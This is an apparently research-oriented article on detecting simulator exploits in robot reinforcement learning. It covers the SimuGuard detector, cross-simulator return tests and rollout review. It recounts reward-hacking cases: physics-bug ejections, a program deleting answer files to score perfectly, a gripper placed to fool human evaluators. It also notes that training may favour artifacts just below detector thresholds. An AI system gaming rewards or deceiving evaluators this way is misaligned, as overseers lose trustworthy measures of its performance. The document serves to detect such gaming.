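3. **Carriers.** If the robot shoves a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves too. SimuGuard finds every body that touched both the object and the robot in the preceding 40 ms. It drops the event if the object's peak speed is below 1.5 times that of the fastest such body.

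A bottle that drops 20 cm into a bin can reach 2.0 m/s, so the second stage flags it only above 3.0 m/s, or 1.5 times that speed. The can would have had to fall almost 25 metres to reach 22 m/s. An object moving at 1.5 times the speed gravity could give it has 2.25 times the kinetic energy, so this stage works much like a loose energy check on a single object.

The gravity stage does most of the filtering. In a task that drops bottles into a dustbin, it removed all 20 events that the first stage had flagged. On 60 human-labelled rollouts from six tasks, it raised the number that agreed with the labels from 39 to 58. The carrier stage removed few events.

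### Replaying a rollout with one change

A flag shows that something odd happened, but not whether it decided the outcome. SimuGuard tests whether it did by rerunning the same rollout with one physical setting changed. The comparison works only if rerunning the rollout without changes gives exactly the same result, because tiny differences grow quickly once bodies touch.

SimuGuard replays a rollout by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and repeating every recorded command from the first step. Loading a saved state from the middle of the rollout isn't exact enough, because saved states omit some of PhysX's internal contact data. Trajectories restored this way drifted apart by millimetres to centimetres. Even a full replay can diverge if one value is missing. MuJoCo's contact solver starts each calculation from a previous solution, and the benchmark LIBERO modifies that starting point.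 All 400 LIBERO rollouts repeated exactly when the starting point was recorded, but none of 33 did when it wasn't. In the benchmark RoboTwin, the success check depends on how far the robot was told to open its gripper. When the replay did not restore that command, only 7 of 12 rollouts had their original outcome.

The timing of the change also matters. Zhou and colleagues first changed settings from the start of the rollout, but this also turned failures without an artifact into successes, because the altered physics changed the grasp and everything after it. They then switched to the new setting 0.1 s before the first artifact, so that the two rollouts were identical until the switch.

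### The can, the basket and the constant

The main tests used LingBot-VA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and also predicts future video. Zhou and colleagues ran it on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. Most artifacts occurred in five tasks with thin-walled containers, such as putting a can into a basket or stacking bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 rollouts on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one.

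In the most extreme case, a can left its basket at 22 m/s after LingBot-VA had placed it and let go. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. The benchmark skips a scene if its demonstration fails, so the artifacts also affected which scenes were included.

False contacts appear to have caused the ejections. In recordings of 99 artifacts from the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm at the moment of ejection. The can had moved less than 1 mm in that step, so it could not have entered the wall. When the researchers traced the two pieces of geometry involved, the pieces were typically 15 mm apart.

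PhysX divides complicated objects into convex pieces and finds the distance between two pieces with an iterative method known as GJK, which narrows down the closest points using triangles. A triangle that is almost a line causes numerical trouble, so version 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The cross product is twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two equal short sides of length L, the left-hand side is L⁴, so the rule discards every such triangle with L below about 1.9 cm. These triangles are perfectly usable, and the small pieces of a thin basket wall are full of them. Without the triangle, the method can stop early with the wrong closest points. PhysX then selects a face on the wrong side of a piece and adds the thickness of the piece to the gap, reporting the sum as an overlap. Removing 21.5 mm in one 4 ms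 step requires 5.4 m/s, close to the median jump of 4.4 m/s in the can's velocity.

Another check that takes little compute is to compare overlap with motion, since the overlap between two bodies can't deepen faster than they move. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for 832 flagged events in the RoboLab benchmark. In 60 of them, the reported depth exceeded the movement by more than 2 mm. A bottle and a robot finger reached an overlap of 30 mm while the bottle moved 0.1 mm. A second measurement can reveal the same fault. In a LIBERO rollout, MuJoCo reported a contact 243 mm deep between a mug and a microwave, while the engine's separate distance function gave 1.4 mm.

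### How violently engines separate bodies

False contacts would do less damage if the engine removed overlaps gently. To test whether it does, Zhou and colleagues ran a separate simulation without a robot. They placed the can in its basket at 300 positions, nearly all with a real overlap, and ran the simulation for half a second. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm.

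| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

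More solver iterations, which normally make a simulation more accurate, nearly doubled the exit speed. Only the limit on separation speed helped much in PhysX. MuJoCo's advantage comes largely from its soft default contacts and shrinks when the user makes them stiffer. Bullet behaved similarly in a simpler test where the can started 20 mm inside the basket floor. It pushed the can out at about 1 m/s by default, but at 10 m/s with stronger error correction.

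Artifacts were also rarer and slower in the two benchmarks that use MuJoCo. SimuGuard found them in 2 of 400 LIBERO rollouts and 5 of 300 RoboCasa rollouts, and none exceeded 1.6 m/s. The tasks and policies differ from RoboTwin's, so these counts alone don't show which engine is less prone to artifacts.

### Repair

PhysX 5.4.0 already uses a much smaller constant, 2⁻⁴⁶, which discards isosceles right triangles only if they are smaller than about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues put this constant into a copy of RoboTwin's simulation library and changed nothing else. When they ran the contact code by itself, all 20 false contacts they tested disappeared, and four real contacts kept their depth. In 100 new rollouts on the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times, against 89 with the original engine, and rollouts with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly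 changed, with 719 successes in 780, against 721 with the original engine.

The repair also changed the models' ranking. The original engine ranked HyVLA, another robot-control model, first of five, although it came fourth on a real robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the real one almost exactly. Each model had only 30 trials on the real robot and the leading models scored close together, so the match may be partly due to luck.

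Limiting the separation speed is easier than changing the engine, but it also affects real contacts. When Zhou and colleagues kept a limit of 1 m/s on for entire rollouts, LingBot-VA improved on the can task but fell from 90 to 50 per cent on a task that involves placing other objects in a basket. A permanent limit is therefore a poor repair. The drop disappeared when they limited only the ejected object, from 0.1 s before the artifact to 0.2 s after it. This brief limit also changed no outcome in 133 rollouts without an artifact, so it is a good test of what an artifact did.

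The smaller constant does not prevent every ejection. In one of 13 standard collision tests, a heavy cube landed on a light one and PhysX shot the light cube away at 63 m/s, nearly five times the speed gravity could produce. The cubes really did overlap, so the new constant made no difference. RoboDojo, a benchmark that runs PhysX on graphics processors, has false contacts that come from a different part of the code. The researchers have not fully traced their source.

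### How far to trust a flag

SimuGuard's flags were reliable on the can task. Five robotics engineers watched 60 clips in random order without knowing which ones had been flagged. They found impossible motion in 37 of the 40 flagged clips and in none of the 20 others, which included the fastest motions from rollouts without an event.

The same thresholds did much worse on RoboLab and RoboDojo. One of the researchers checked 200 flagged rollouts, and the weighted estimates of the share with real artifacts were 26 per cent for RoboLab and 30 per cent for RoboDojo. Many false alarms in RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slid on a table and from objects that dropped at the start. SimuGuard missed a fault in only one of 200 unflagged rollouts. The type of contact helps separate real artifacts from false alarms. On RoboDojo, 15 of 18 flags were real when the overlap had grown faster than the bodies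 moved, but only 8 of 62 were when the overlap was shallower than 3 mm.

On RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues compared SimuGuard's three stages with simple limits, each adjusted to flag the same share of rollouts. SimuGuard found 84 per cent of the real artifacts, against 65 per cent for a limit on top speed and 34 per cent for a limit on overlap depth. A speed limit chosen using human labels did about as well overall as SimuGuard, which had not used them. A new project has no such labels at first, and a plausible guess at the limit can be far off. A limit of 1 m/s flagged 43 per cent of all rollouts, and only a tenth of those contained real artifacts.

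SimuGuard also misses artifacts in which no object is launched. In RoboLab, for example, some objects stuck to the gripper after it opened. Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate rule to flag objects that touch only the fingers and travel at least 10 cm with them after release. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 rollouts. Of 20 flagged rollouts that were checked, 10 showed an object sticking to the gripper or passing through it.

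Recording adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time to each 4 ms step of simulated time in RoboTwin. In LIBERO, it adds 2.8 ms per step, which lengthens the whole run by 23 per cent.

### When an artifact becomes an exploit

SimuGuard audits evaluations of fixed policies, where artifacts mostly hurt performance. But 19 of LingBot-VA's successful rollouts on the five container tasks contained an artifact. Sixteen of these involved the can, which could fly up and land back in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed all 19 with the ejection slowed, 10 became failures, so those successes had depended on the simulator's error. During reinforcement learning, they would have earned the same reward as valid successes.

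That alone would not make the ejection an exploit that training reinforces. In the can task, 16 of 37 rollouts with an artifact succeeded (43 per cent), compared with 51 of 53 without one (96 per cent), so a policy that could influence the ejection would get more reward by avoiding it. In a harder task, where careful placement worked only 30 per cent of the time, an ejection that worked 43 per cent of the time would be the better option. In the stress test with RoboTwin's settings, the can landed a median of 1.55 metres away, so a reward for moving it far from the basket would favour the false contact from the start. The policy would also have to trigger the artifact often enough, though not reliably, since the Q\*bert agent's exploit failed in most test rollouts and still raised the average score.

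Using such a detector during training would require several changes. SimuGuard monitors the objects in a task, but a false contact may launch a walking robot itself, so the robot's own parts need monitoring too. The thresholds need recalibrating, because a proper kick changes a ball's velocity by far more than 0.35 m/s in one step. The monitor also has to keep the largest value from the physics steps within each policy action. The mjlab framework can evaluate a measurement at every physics step, but it then averages the values over the action, so a jump of 5 m/s in one of ten steps would appear as 0.5 m/s.

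Recording every physics step would take too much computing time. At 7.5 ms per step, a training run of one billion steps would need 87 extra days on a single process. Recording 1 per cent of the rollouts would take about 21 hours. The rollouts with the highest returns are the natural ones to record first, because training will reinforce them.

On two benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags were real. The training code should therefore not punish every flagged rollout, because most of the punishment would fall on legitimate fast motion. A better test is to replay the rollout with the suspected ejection slowed and the reward function unchanged, and see whether the reward disappears. This comes close to applying the definition of a simulator exploit directly. The rollout will not repeat without a record of every random push and every change the training code makes to the robot's mass or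 friction.

Training would favour artifacts just below the thresholds, as it would with a per-step limit on energy. A false contact that adds 0.3 m/s in every 4 ms step never meets the first condition, but it accelerates an object from rest to 3 m/s in 40 ms. The alarm on the accumulated energy residual would catch this.

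## Does the behaviour survive a finer time step or another simulator?

Energy and contact checks find only the kinds of fault they were designed for. A more general test uses the exploit's dependence on a particular error in the simulator. The developer freezes the policy, runs it in a reference simulation where that error is likely to be absent or different, and compares the returns. Most of the return should disappear if it came from a fault in the simulated floor, but not if it came from walking. The test can expose faults that nobody anticipated, although it doesn't identify them.

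### The share of return lost

Let J be a policy's average return in the training simulator and J′ its average return in the reference simulation. The share of return lost is

L = (J − J′) / J.

Suppose a sound walking policy averages 1,000 points in training and 930 in the reference simulation, a loss of 7 per cent. A second policy gains speed from false contacts with the floor and averages 1,400 points in training. In the reference simulation it stays upright but does not move forward, and its average falls by 57 per cent to 600, below that of the sound policy.

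This measure understates the loss when a robot gets points for doing nothing. If any robot that stands still earns 600 points, the exploiting policy has lost everything it gained by moving. Subtracting the return J₀ of a motionless robot corrects for this:

L₀ = (J − J′) / (J − J₀).

The sound policy now loses 70 of its 400 points, or 17.5 per cent, and the exploiting policy loses all 800. Singh had this problem when testing policies from nine learned simulators in a physics engine. The policies from two of the simulators stood still and ignored every command, but their returns ranked those simulators third and fourth. Singh then added a walking score, which gives 0.069 for standing still and 0.942 for a good walking policy.

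Both runs also need the same reward function. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *UniLab*, took care of this when they tested frozen policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in the engines MuJoCo and MotrixSim. Each policy kept the reward weights from its training engine and ran for 100 rollouts in each engine. Their average returns give these values of L:

| Task | Trained in MotrixSim, tested in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, tested in MotrixSim |
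|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Dance | 0.2% | less than 0.1% |
| Shuttle run | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Wall flip | 5.9% | 3.9% |

Nobody checked these policies for exploits, but the small losses suggest that they are mostly sound. The losses vary with the task, so a limit of 2 per cent would suit walking but falsely flag every flip.

A low loss suggests that the tested policy isn't exploiting the simulator, but the next training run may find a policy with a much larger gap between simulated and true return. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) judge a learned simulator by the largest such gap that any policy can produce.

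### Changing the settings of the same engine

The easiest reference simulation to use is the training simulator with half the time step. It takes about twice the computing time and needs no new robot model. The shorter step reduces the energy that comes from integration error. The soft robots that obtained long time steps by evolving few cells would lose their advantage if the step were short and fixed.

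*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) used this method to compare five engines, with each engine's own run at a time step of 1/64 ms as the reference. In one test, a simulated hand held a capsule while the arm swung around. The largest time step at which the hand kept its grip was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. The hand kept its grip in all four engines when the step was short enough, so the drops at longer steps were numerical errors. The comparison is old and comes from MuJoCo's developers, but it shows how much a physical outcome can depend on the time step.

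A test that halves the time step should leave everything else unchanged. If the policy acted every two steps before, it must now act every four, or it will react twice as fast as in training. Settings that apply per step also need adjusting. Erez and colleagues note that Bullet's joint damping roughly specified the fraction of velocity kept at each step. With a 10 ms step, a joint that keeps 90 per cent of its velocity per step would keep only 81 per cent over the same 10 ms if the step were halved and the setting left alone.

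A shorter step doesn't correct wrong equations. In 2015, PhysX left out Coriolis forces, which affect bodies moving within a rotating system, and a shorter step would not have added them. A shorter step can even make a false contact push bodies apart faster, because halving the step doubles the speed needed to remove the same overlap in one step. For the can in the basket, that speed would rise from 5.4 to 10.8 m/s. An exploit based on such a contact might produce a higher return in the finer simulation, so a large rise also needs investigating.

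Another easy change is to give the contact solver more iterations, which exposes policies that depend on the solver stopping before it converges. *∇Mimic* (2026), a paper on teaching humanoids to imitate recorded motions, reports no measurable difference in one policy's score between 10 and 100 iterations. But extra iterations don't remove a false contact, and in the stress test by Zhou and colleagues, they nearly doubled the speed of the ejected can.

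The developer can also change masses and friction coefficients by a few per cent. A sound gait should still work, while an exploit that needs two corners to meet at an exact angle may fail. *PaletteSim* (2026) points out that this test is poor at detecting errors in the engine itself, because an engine applies the same contact rules whatever the mass and friction. The test also reveals little about a policy trained with randomized masses and friction, since training has already favoured behaviour that survives such changes.

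### A second engine and the real robot

Switching to a second physics engine changes the integrator, the contact solver and the collision detection together. This takes mostly human work, because someone has to rebuild the robot in the new engine and match its motors, joint limits and friction. Some robotics teams now do this routinely. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training system for humanoids, replays each policy in MuJoCo and then in a third simulator, Webots, before it is tried on the robot. The Webots run uses the same robot model and interface as the real deployment, so it can also catch errors in the software around the policy. Failures at any stage can lead to changes in the training simulator.

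The second simulator should use a physics engine independent of the first one's. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill are separate robot-learning frameworks, but both run on PhysX, so a policy that exploits a PhysX error may do equally well in both.

No engine is a perfect reference either. *GAUGE* (2026) compared several engines with measurements of real objects and found that none was best for rigid bodies, cloth and soft solids alike. In one test with abrupt contacts, the error of the best engine, Isaac Sim, was 1.5 times the variation between repeated real trials, while the errors of two other engines were 6 and 10 times that variation. In a box toss described in *PaletteSim*, the closest prediction across all tested engines and masses missed the measured landing point by 7 mm. A reference engine is useful when its errors differ from those of the training engine, even if they are no smaller.

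The second engine also becomes less useful as a reference the more developers rely on it. If they train 50 policies and keep the one that scores best in the second engine, they are also selecting for policies that benefit from that engine's errors. Testing the chosen policy in a third engine that played no part in the selection avoids this problem.

The real robot is the most expensive reference, and an exploiting policy may damage it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a way to correct the results of many simulated trials with a few real ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. The team then runs 20 real trials, each matched to a simulated one. In these 20 pairs, the simulated robot succeeds 18 times and the real robot 14 times. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 70 per cent. If the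 simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails in four pairs, and the outcomes match in the other 16, the standard error is about 9 points. Twenty pairs can therefore reveal an exploit that accounts for most of the successes, but not one that adds a few per cent.

### Why single trajectories cannot be compared

Contact makes tiny differences grow, so it doesn't work to run the policy once in each simulator and look for the moment when the two paths separate. If each contact multiplied a difference by ten, two robots that started a billionth of a metre apart would be a metre apart after nine contacts, and a walking robot makes that many in a few seconds.

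*PhysLDM* (2026), a paper on simulating soft objects, describes this effect within a single simulator. It ran the same solver twice on 300 scenes with identical inputs. The median difference was 0.5 mm, but a substantial minority of scenes diverged. In all of those, the two runs agreed to within a millimetre until the object hit the ground. When a falling racket lands, for example, a microscopic difference can change which corner touches first, and so which way the racket bounces. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) found a similar pattern for rigid bodies. The outcome of a short simulation changed smoothly with the policy's parameters, but the outcome of a long one became extremely sensitive to them.

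Erez and colleagues dealt with this by restarting from the reference trajectory and measuring deviations only over short stretches. That works for measuring an engine's accuracy, but a test for exploits has to cover whole rollouts, because the return accumulates from start to finish.

The policy must also choose its own actions in the reference simulation rather than replay recorded ones. Singh replayed recorded joint commands from a walking robot in a physics model of the same robot. After two seconds, the predicted state was further from the recording than if the model had assumed that nothing had changed. But a walking policy that could react to what it observed almost never fell in the same model, so replaying fixed commands would have made legitimate behaviour look like an exploit.

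The test therefore has to compare distributions over many rollouts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, did this for simulators that run on graphics processors, where identical starts can lead to different outcomes both within a run and between runs. They rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. To compare two sets of n final positions, x₁ … xₙ and y₁ … yₙ, they calculated

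W = min (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − y_π(i)|,

where the minimum runs over all ways π of pairing the positions. W is the average distance between partners in the best pairing. It is small when the cubes end up in similar places overall, even if individual cubes have swapped positions. Compared with 16 trials using a real ball and cubes, W was 2.5 cm for ManiSkill and 4.0 cm for MJX, a version of MuJoCo.

Comparing average returns often works if there are enough rollouts. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 200 points. With 100 rollouts in each simulator, the standard error of the difference is about 28 points, so the sound policy's loss of 70 is 2.5 standard errors from zero. With ten rollouts in each, the standard error is about 89 points and the loss could be due to chance. Exploits that rarely work require even more rollouts. An exploit that succeeds in one rollout in 100 on average is missing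 from 37 per cent of samples of 100 rollouts, and the policy then looks sound in both simulators. The highest returns are worth comparing separately, because a few enormous scores may come from an exploit even when most returns are similar in both simulators.

### When a sound policy loses return

A large loss doesn't prove that a policy exploits anything. The policy may be brittle, meaning that its behaviour is physically possible but too finely tuned to one simulator. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained G1 policies to imitate 14 motions and tested them in four simulators. A rollout failed if the average position error of the body exceeded half a metre. The success rates were:

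| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Testing the policies in *UniLab* in another simulator would make nearly all of them look like exploiters, but they were more likely brittle, since they were rewarded for following given motions and trained without random changes to physical parameters. Policies transferred badly even between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which share the PhysX engine. Training in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together raised the success rate in MuJoCo to about 56 per cent.

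*SimEX* (2026) describes an even larger loss. An AI coding agent developed robot control methods in MuJoCo, then moved them to Isaac Sim without access to that simulator's state or source code. On a barcode-scanning task, their success rate started near zero but rose sharply after one trial and one repair.

When a policy scores lower in a second simulator, changing one difference between the simulators at a time helps to locate the cause. *∇Mimic* reports that a motion-imitating policy scored 0.87 in its training simulator and 0.75 in another, a loss of 14 per cent. The training simulator let the robot's limbs pass through each other. Turning on collisions between the robot's own parts was enough to cause the drop, while the shape of the collision surfaces accounted for only about 0.02. The policy may have exploited the missing collisions by moving an arm through the body to earn reward,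 or it may have stumbled when its legs touched for the first time. Checking the original rollouts for overlapping limbs would help to decide between these explanations.

A trusted controller can also be run in both simulators. If its performance drops by 15 per cent, a similar drop in the new policy is probably due to how the simulators differ. Training again in the reference simulation is another test, but it takes more computation. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) proposes a method that could be used for this, although its aim is to make training easier. It takes the motion learned in one simulator and trains a new policy to imitate it in another that better matches the robot. If the new policy succeeds, the motion is possible there and the old policy was merely brittle. A failure is weaker evidence, because training can fail for many reasons.

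### The ANYmal D audit

Singh's audit, published in November 2026, shows how far training returns can diverge from behaviour in a reference simulation. Singh examined the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, by rebuilding its neural network and training three versions on about 160 of the 200 seconds of simulated walking that the original developers released. Singh then trained a policy inside each network for 500 updates, with 4,096 simulated robots taking 100 steps per update.

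The reference was a MuJoCo model that Singh built by hand from the manufacturer's description of the robot. Singh fitted friction and three other constants to the recorded walking and fixed them before training any policy. The model also had to pass a test with a trusted policy, the original developers' own. That policy fell in only 1 of 80 rollouts and followed speed commands about as accurately as in the recording.

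The policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 rollouts in the networks they were trained in, but in all 80 rollouts in MuJoCo. Their training returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' released network had a lower return, 2.07, and fell in only 10 per cent of its MuJoCo rollouts. Returns from different networks are not strictly comparable, but choosing the policy with the highest return would have meant choosing one that fell in every MuJoCo rollout.

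The recording contained no falls, so the networks had not learned to predict one. Even when Singh gave them the true states leading up to a real fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases. A policy could move in ways that would topple the robot and still collect reward, which Singh calls model exploitation. The policies had little training, so brittleness may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the networks rarely predicted a fall.

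A later experiment in the audit shows that a more accurate simulator can produce worse policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted that model's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. A simulator's accuracy on recorded motion is a poor guide to its accuracy in the states that a policy reaches during training. The same is true of a hand-written simulator tuned to match recordings of a real robot.

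The audit doesn't show how often policies exploit hand-written simulators. A physics engine computes gravity and floor contact in every state, so a robot that loses its balance falls even if nobody has ever recorded a fall. Its errors are more likely to occur in particular contacts or fast motions than in every state missing from a training set. The audit also covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh tested nothing on hardware. MuJoCo served as the reference throughout, so the results don't show how training would exploit MuJoCo's own errors.

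## What does watching rollouts reveal, and what does it miss?

By watching a policy move, a developer can often see within seconds what it is doing, which a lower return in a second simulator doesn't show. The developer can also notice behaviour that nobody had thought to check for. But training produces far more rollouts than anyone can watch, and ordinary video misses some of the most important events.

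### High scores that a closer look explained

The StarCraft II agents that left their armies to the game's built-in player looked fine in the training statistics. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were going up and his team thought training was going as planned. The team discovered the trick only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, bred virtual creatures to jump as high as possible. As Lehman and colleagues relate, Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely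 tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better.

The video showed the creatures somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as the body turned over. The score tracked the block that started lowest, which was the foot, so the somersault counted as an enormous jump. As with Sims's falling creatures, the fault was in the score, not the simulator, so an energy check would not have caught it.

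Robert Feldt became suspicious of the near-perfect scores in his work on aircraft braking because he had expected the search to take many generations and the solutions worked even for heavy bombers. He looked for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then suspected the physics simulator. The solutions relied on a number overflow in the calculation of the force when the aircraft's hook catches the cable. The discovery later contributed to early work on using evolutionary search to test software.

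A plot of the braking force could have exposed this error, though an animation of the landing might not have. An aircraft that lands at speed v and stops within a distance d must decelerate at an average of v²/(2d). At 70 m/s and 100 metres, that is 24.5 m/s², or 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity, so a solution that stops the aircraft with almost no recorded force can't be right.

### The half-cheetah that broke its simulator

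Half-Cheetah is a standard MuJoCo task in which a flat, two-legged figure earns reward for running forwards as fast as possible. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, automatically tuned the settings of an existing learning algorithm on this task. The resulting agents reached about ten times the return of agents tuned by a human expert. Some had learned to cartwheel continuously, which was far faster than running. A few became so fast that the simulator stopped with an overflow error.

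Four of the researchers tell the same story in a blog post, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They reproduce a typical MuJoCo warning, which reports an invalid or huge acceleration after 40.42 seconds of simulated time. They explain that the cartwheel developed from stumbling and flipping over. One tuning method returned agents to an earlier state when their performance dropped, and agents tuned this way never learned to cartwheel in one set of experiments. A policy that suddenly gets worse is also worth watching, because its failures may be the first step towards an exploit.

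A body can cartwheel under correct physics, so the cartwheel alone doesn't make this a simulator exploit. The speed is more suspicious. With the most successful tuning method, the five best agents averaged a return of around 50,000 over 1,000 steps, or 50 per step. The reward is mostly forward speed in metres per second, so they were moving at roughly 180 km/h. A body one metre across would have to turn about 16 times a second to roll that fast without slipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute the runaway speed to a bug in the Half-Cheetah environment. Running the same policies with a shorter time step would show how much of the speed depends on numerical error.

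### Which rollouts to watch

The rollouts with the highest returns are the first to record and the first to watch. Suppose ten rollouts in a batch of 10,000 contain an exploit, and the exploit raises their returns enough to put all ten among the 100 highest. Watching 25 clips chosen at random from those 100 gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the exploit. Choosing from the whole batch would take about 2,600 clips for the same chance.

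When the learning curve jumps suddenly, it is also worth watching clips from just before and just after the jump. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary system for repairing faulty programs, which scored each program by comparing its output with files of correct answers. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, though they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing.

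Rollouts with unusual speeds, heights or contact forces can reveal an exploit before it raises the agent's return. The Q\*bert agent's exploit usually failed, and a robot that launches itself into the air may land on its head and score badly. Such a rollout would rank near the bottom by return but near the top by maximum speed.

A random sample is still necessary because some exploits don't stand out in any of these ways. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its speed and height may have been unremarkable, but anyone watching would notice. If an exploit occurs in a share p of all rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random clips is

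1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of rollouts with the exploit | 100 clips | 300 clips | 3,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If an exploit appears in a fraction p of clips, a viewer needs to watch about 3/p of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 clips when p is 1 per cent and 3,000 when p is 0.1 per cent. At 20 seconds per clip, 300 clips take 100 minutes to watch and 3,000 take almost 17 hours. These figures assume the viewer recognizes the exploit every time it appears. A viewer who recognizes it only half the time needs twice as many clips.

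If 300 random clips show no exploits, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the policy's rollouts contain a visible exploit, but a rate of 0.5 per cent remains quite possible. The result applies only to the policy that produced the clips, and a rare exploit can become common within a few more rounds of training. Watching 50 clips at regular intervals during training is therefore safer than watching 500 at the end.

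### What to draw on the video

At 30 frames per second, video frames are 33 milliseconds apart. A simulator advances about eight steps between frames if its time step is 4 ms, and about 17 if it is 2 ms. The false contacts that Zhou and colleagues found last a single step, so a video can miss them. The can ejected at 22 m/s moves 73 cm between frames, so a viewer sees it jump impossibly from inside the basket to far outside it, but cannot see what caused the jump.

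Developers can see events too brief for ordinary video by recording every physics step around a suspicious event and rendering one frame for each. A 4 ms step gives 250 frames per simulated second. Playing these at 25 frames per second slows the motion tenfold, so the 0.4 seconds around an ejection last four seconds on screen. If the developer has to keep the ordinary frame rate, each frame should at least display the largest contact force since the previous frame, because otherwise a force that lasts one step usually won't appear in the video.

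Some additions to the picture make faults much easier to recognize:

- **Contact forces**, as arrows at the points where they act. A long arrow between two objects that barely touch suggests a false contact.
- **Overlaps**, in a bright colour and with the depth that the engine reports. For the can in the basket, the label would contradict the picture, which would show a gap.
- **Collision shapes**, drawn over the visible surfaces. Engines often compute contacts with simpler shapes than the ones on screen, and a gap in the picture may be a real contact between those shapes.
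- **Motor forces and outside forces**, in a colour different from that of contact forces.

Drawing forces and contacts on the video would help detect an exploit known as box surfing. In the hide-and-seek experiments that Dharna and colleagues recount, agents climbed onto a box and rode it across the floor into a shelter. They could do this because the simulation let an agent move itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground. On plain video, this might look like clever use of a box. An arrow pushing the agent forwards while it touches only the box it is moving would reveal the flaw in the physics.

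Plotting the energy residual below the video also helps the viewer see where to stop and step through the frames.

### What people fail to see

People can judge such events well in slow playback, as the robotics engineers who rated SimuGuard's clips did. But the camera angle can mislead them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents without a hand-written reward. A person repeatedly saw two short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward function from these choices and trained the agent on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

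In one grasping task, a simulated robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it seemed to hold the object without having grasped it. The evaluators had only one view, and a single camera records an object's direction much better than its distance. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at right angles to the first would also have exposed the gap, as would a display of contacts, which would have shown none between the gripper and the object.

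The physics worked as intended in this case, so it was not a simulator exploit. It matters for reviewing rollouts because the reward came from human judgements, so training favoured any motion that looked like a grasp, even if it wasn't one. A developer who watches clips after training puts much less pressure on the policy. Some pressure returns if the developer discards every policy that looks wrong, as also happens when a developer uses a second engine to choose between policies. Reserving one camera angle for the final inspection reduces the risk of choosing a policy that only looks right.

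In 2026, Dharna and colleagues drew a broader lesson from the case: optimizing against human judgement can shape what the person sees instead of producing the intended skill. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct an agent that exploits an inaccurate learned reward. That works only if the people giving the feedback can tell the exploit from the intended behaviour.

Viewers also need to know the subject. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for underground rock layers that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very highly and delighted the experimenters. But the proposed layers were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert who saw them said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them. In robotics, someone who has worked with the real machine may notice things a layperson would miss,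 such as a motor that reverses too quickly or a foot that grips too well.

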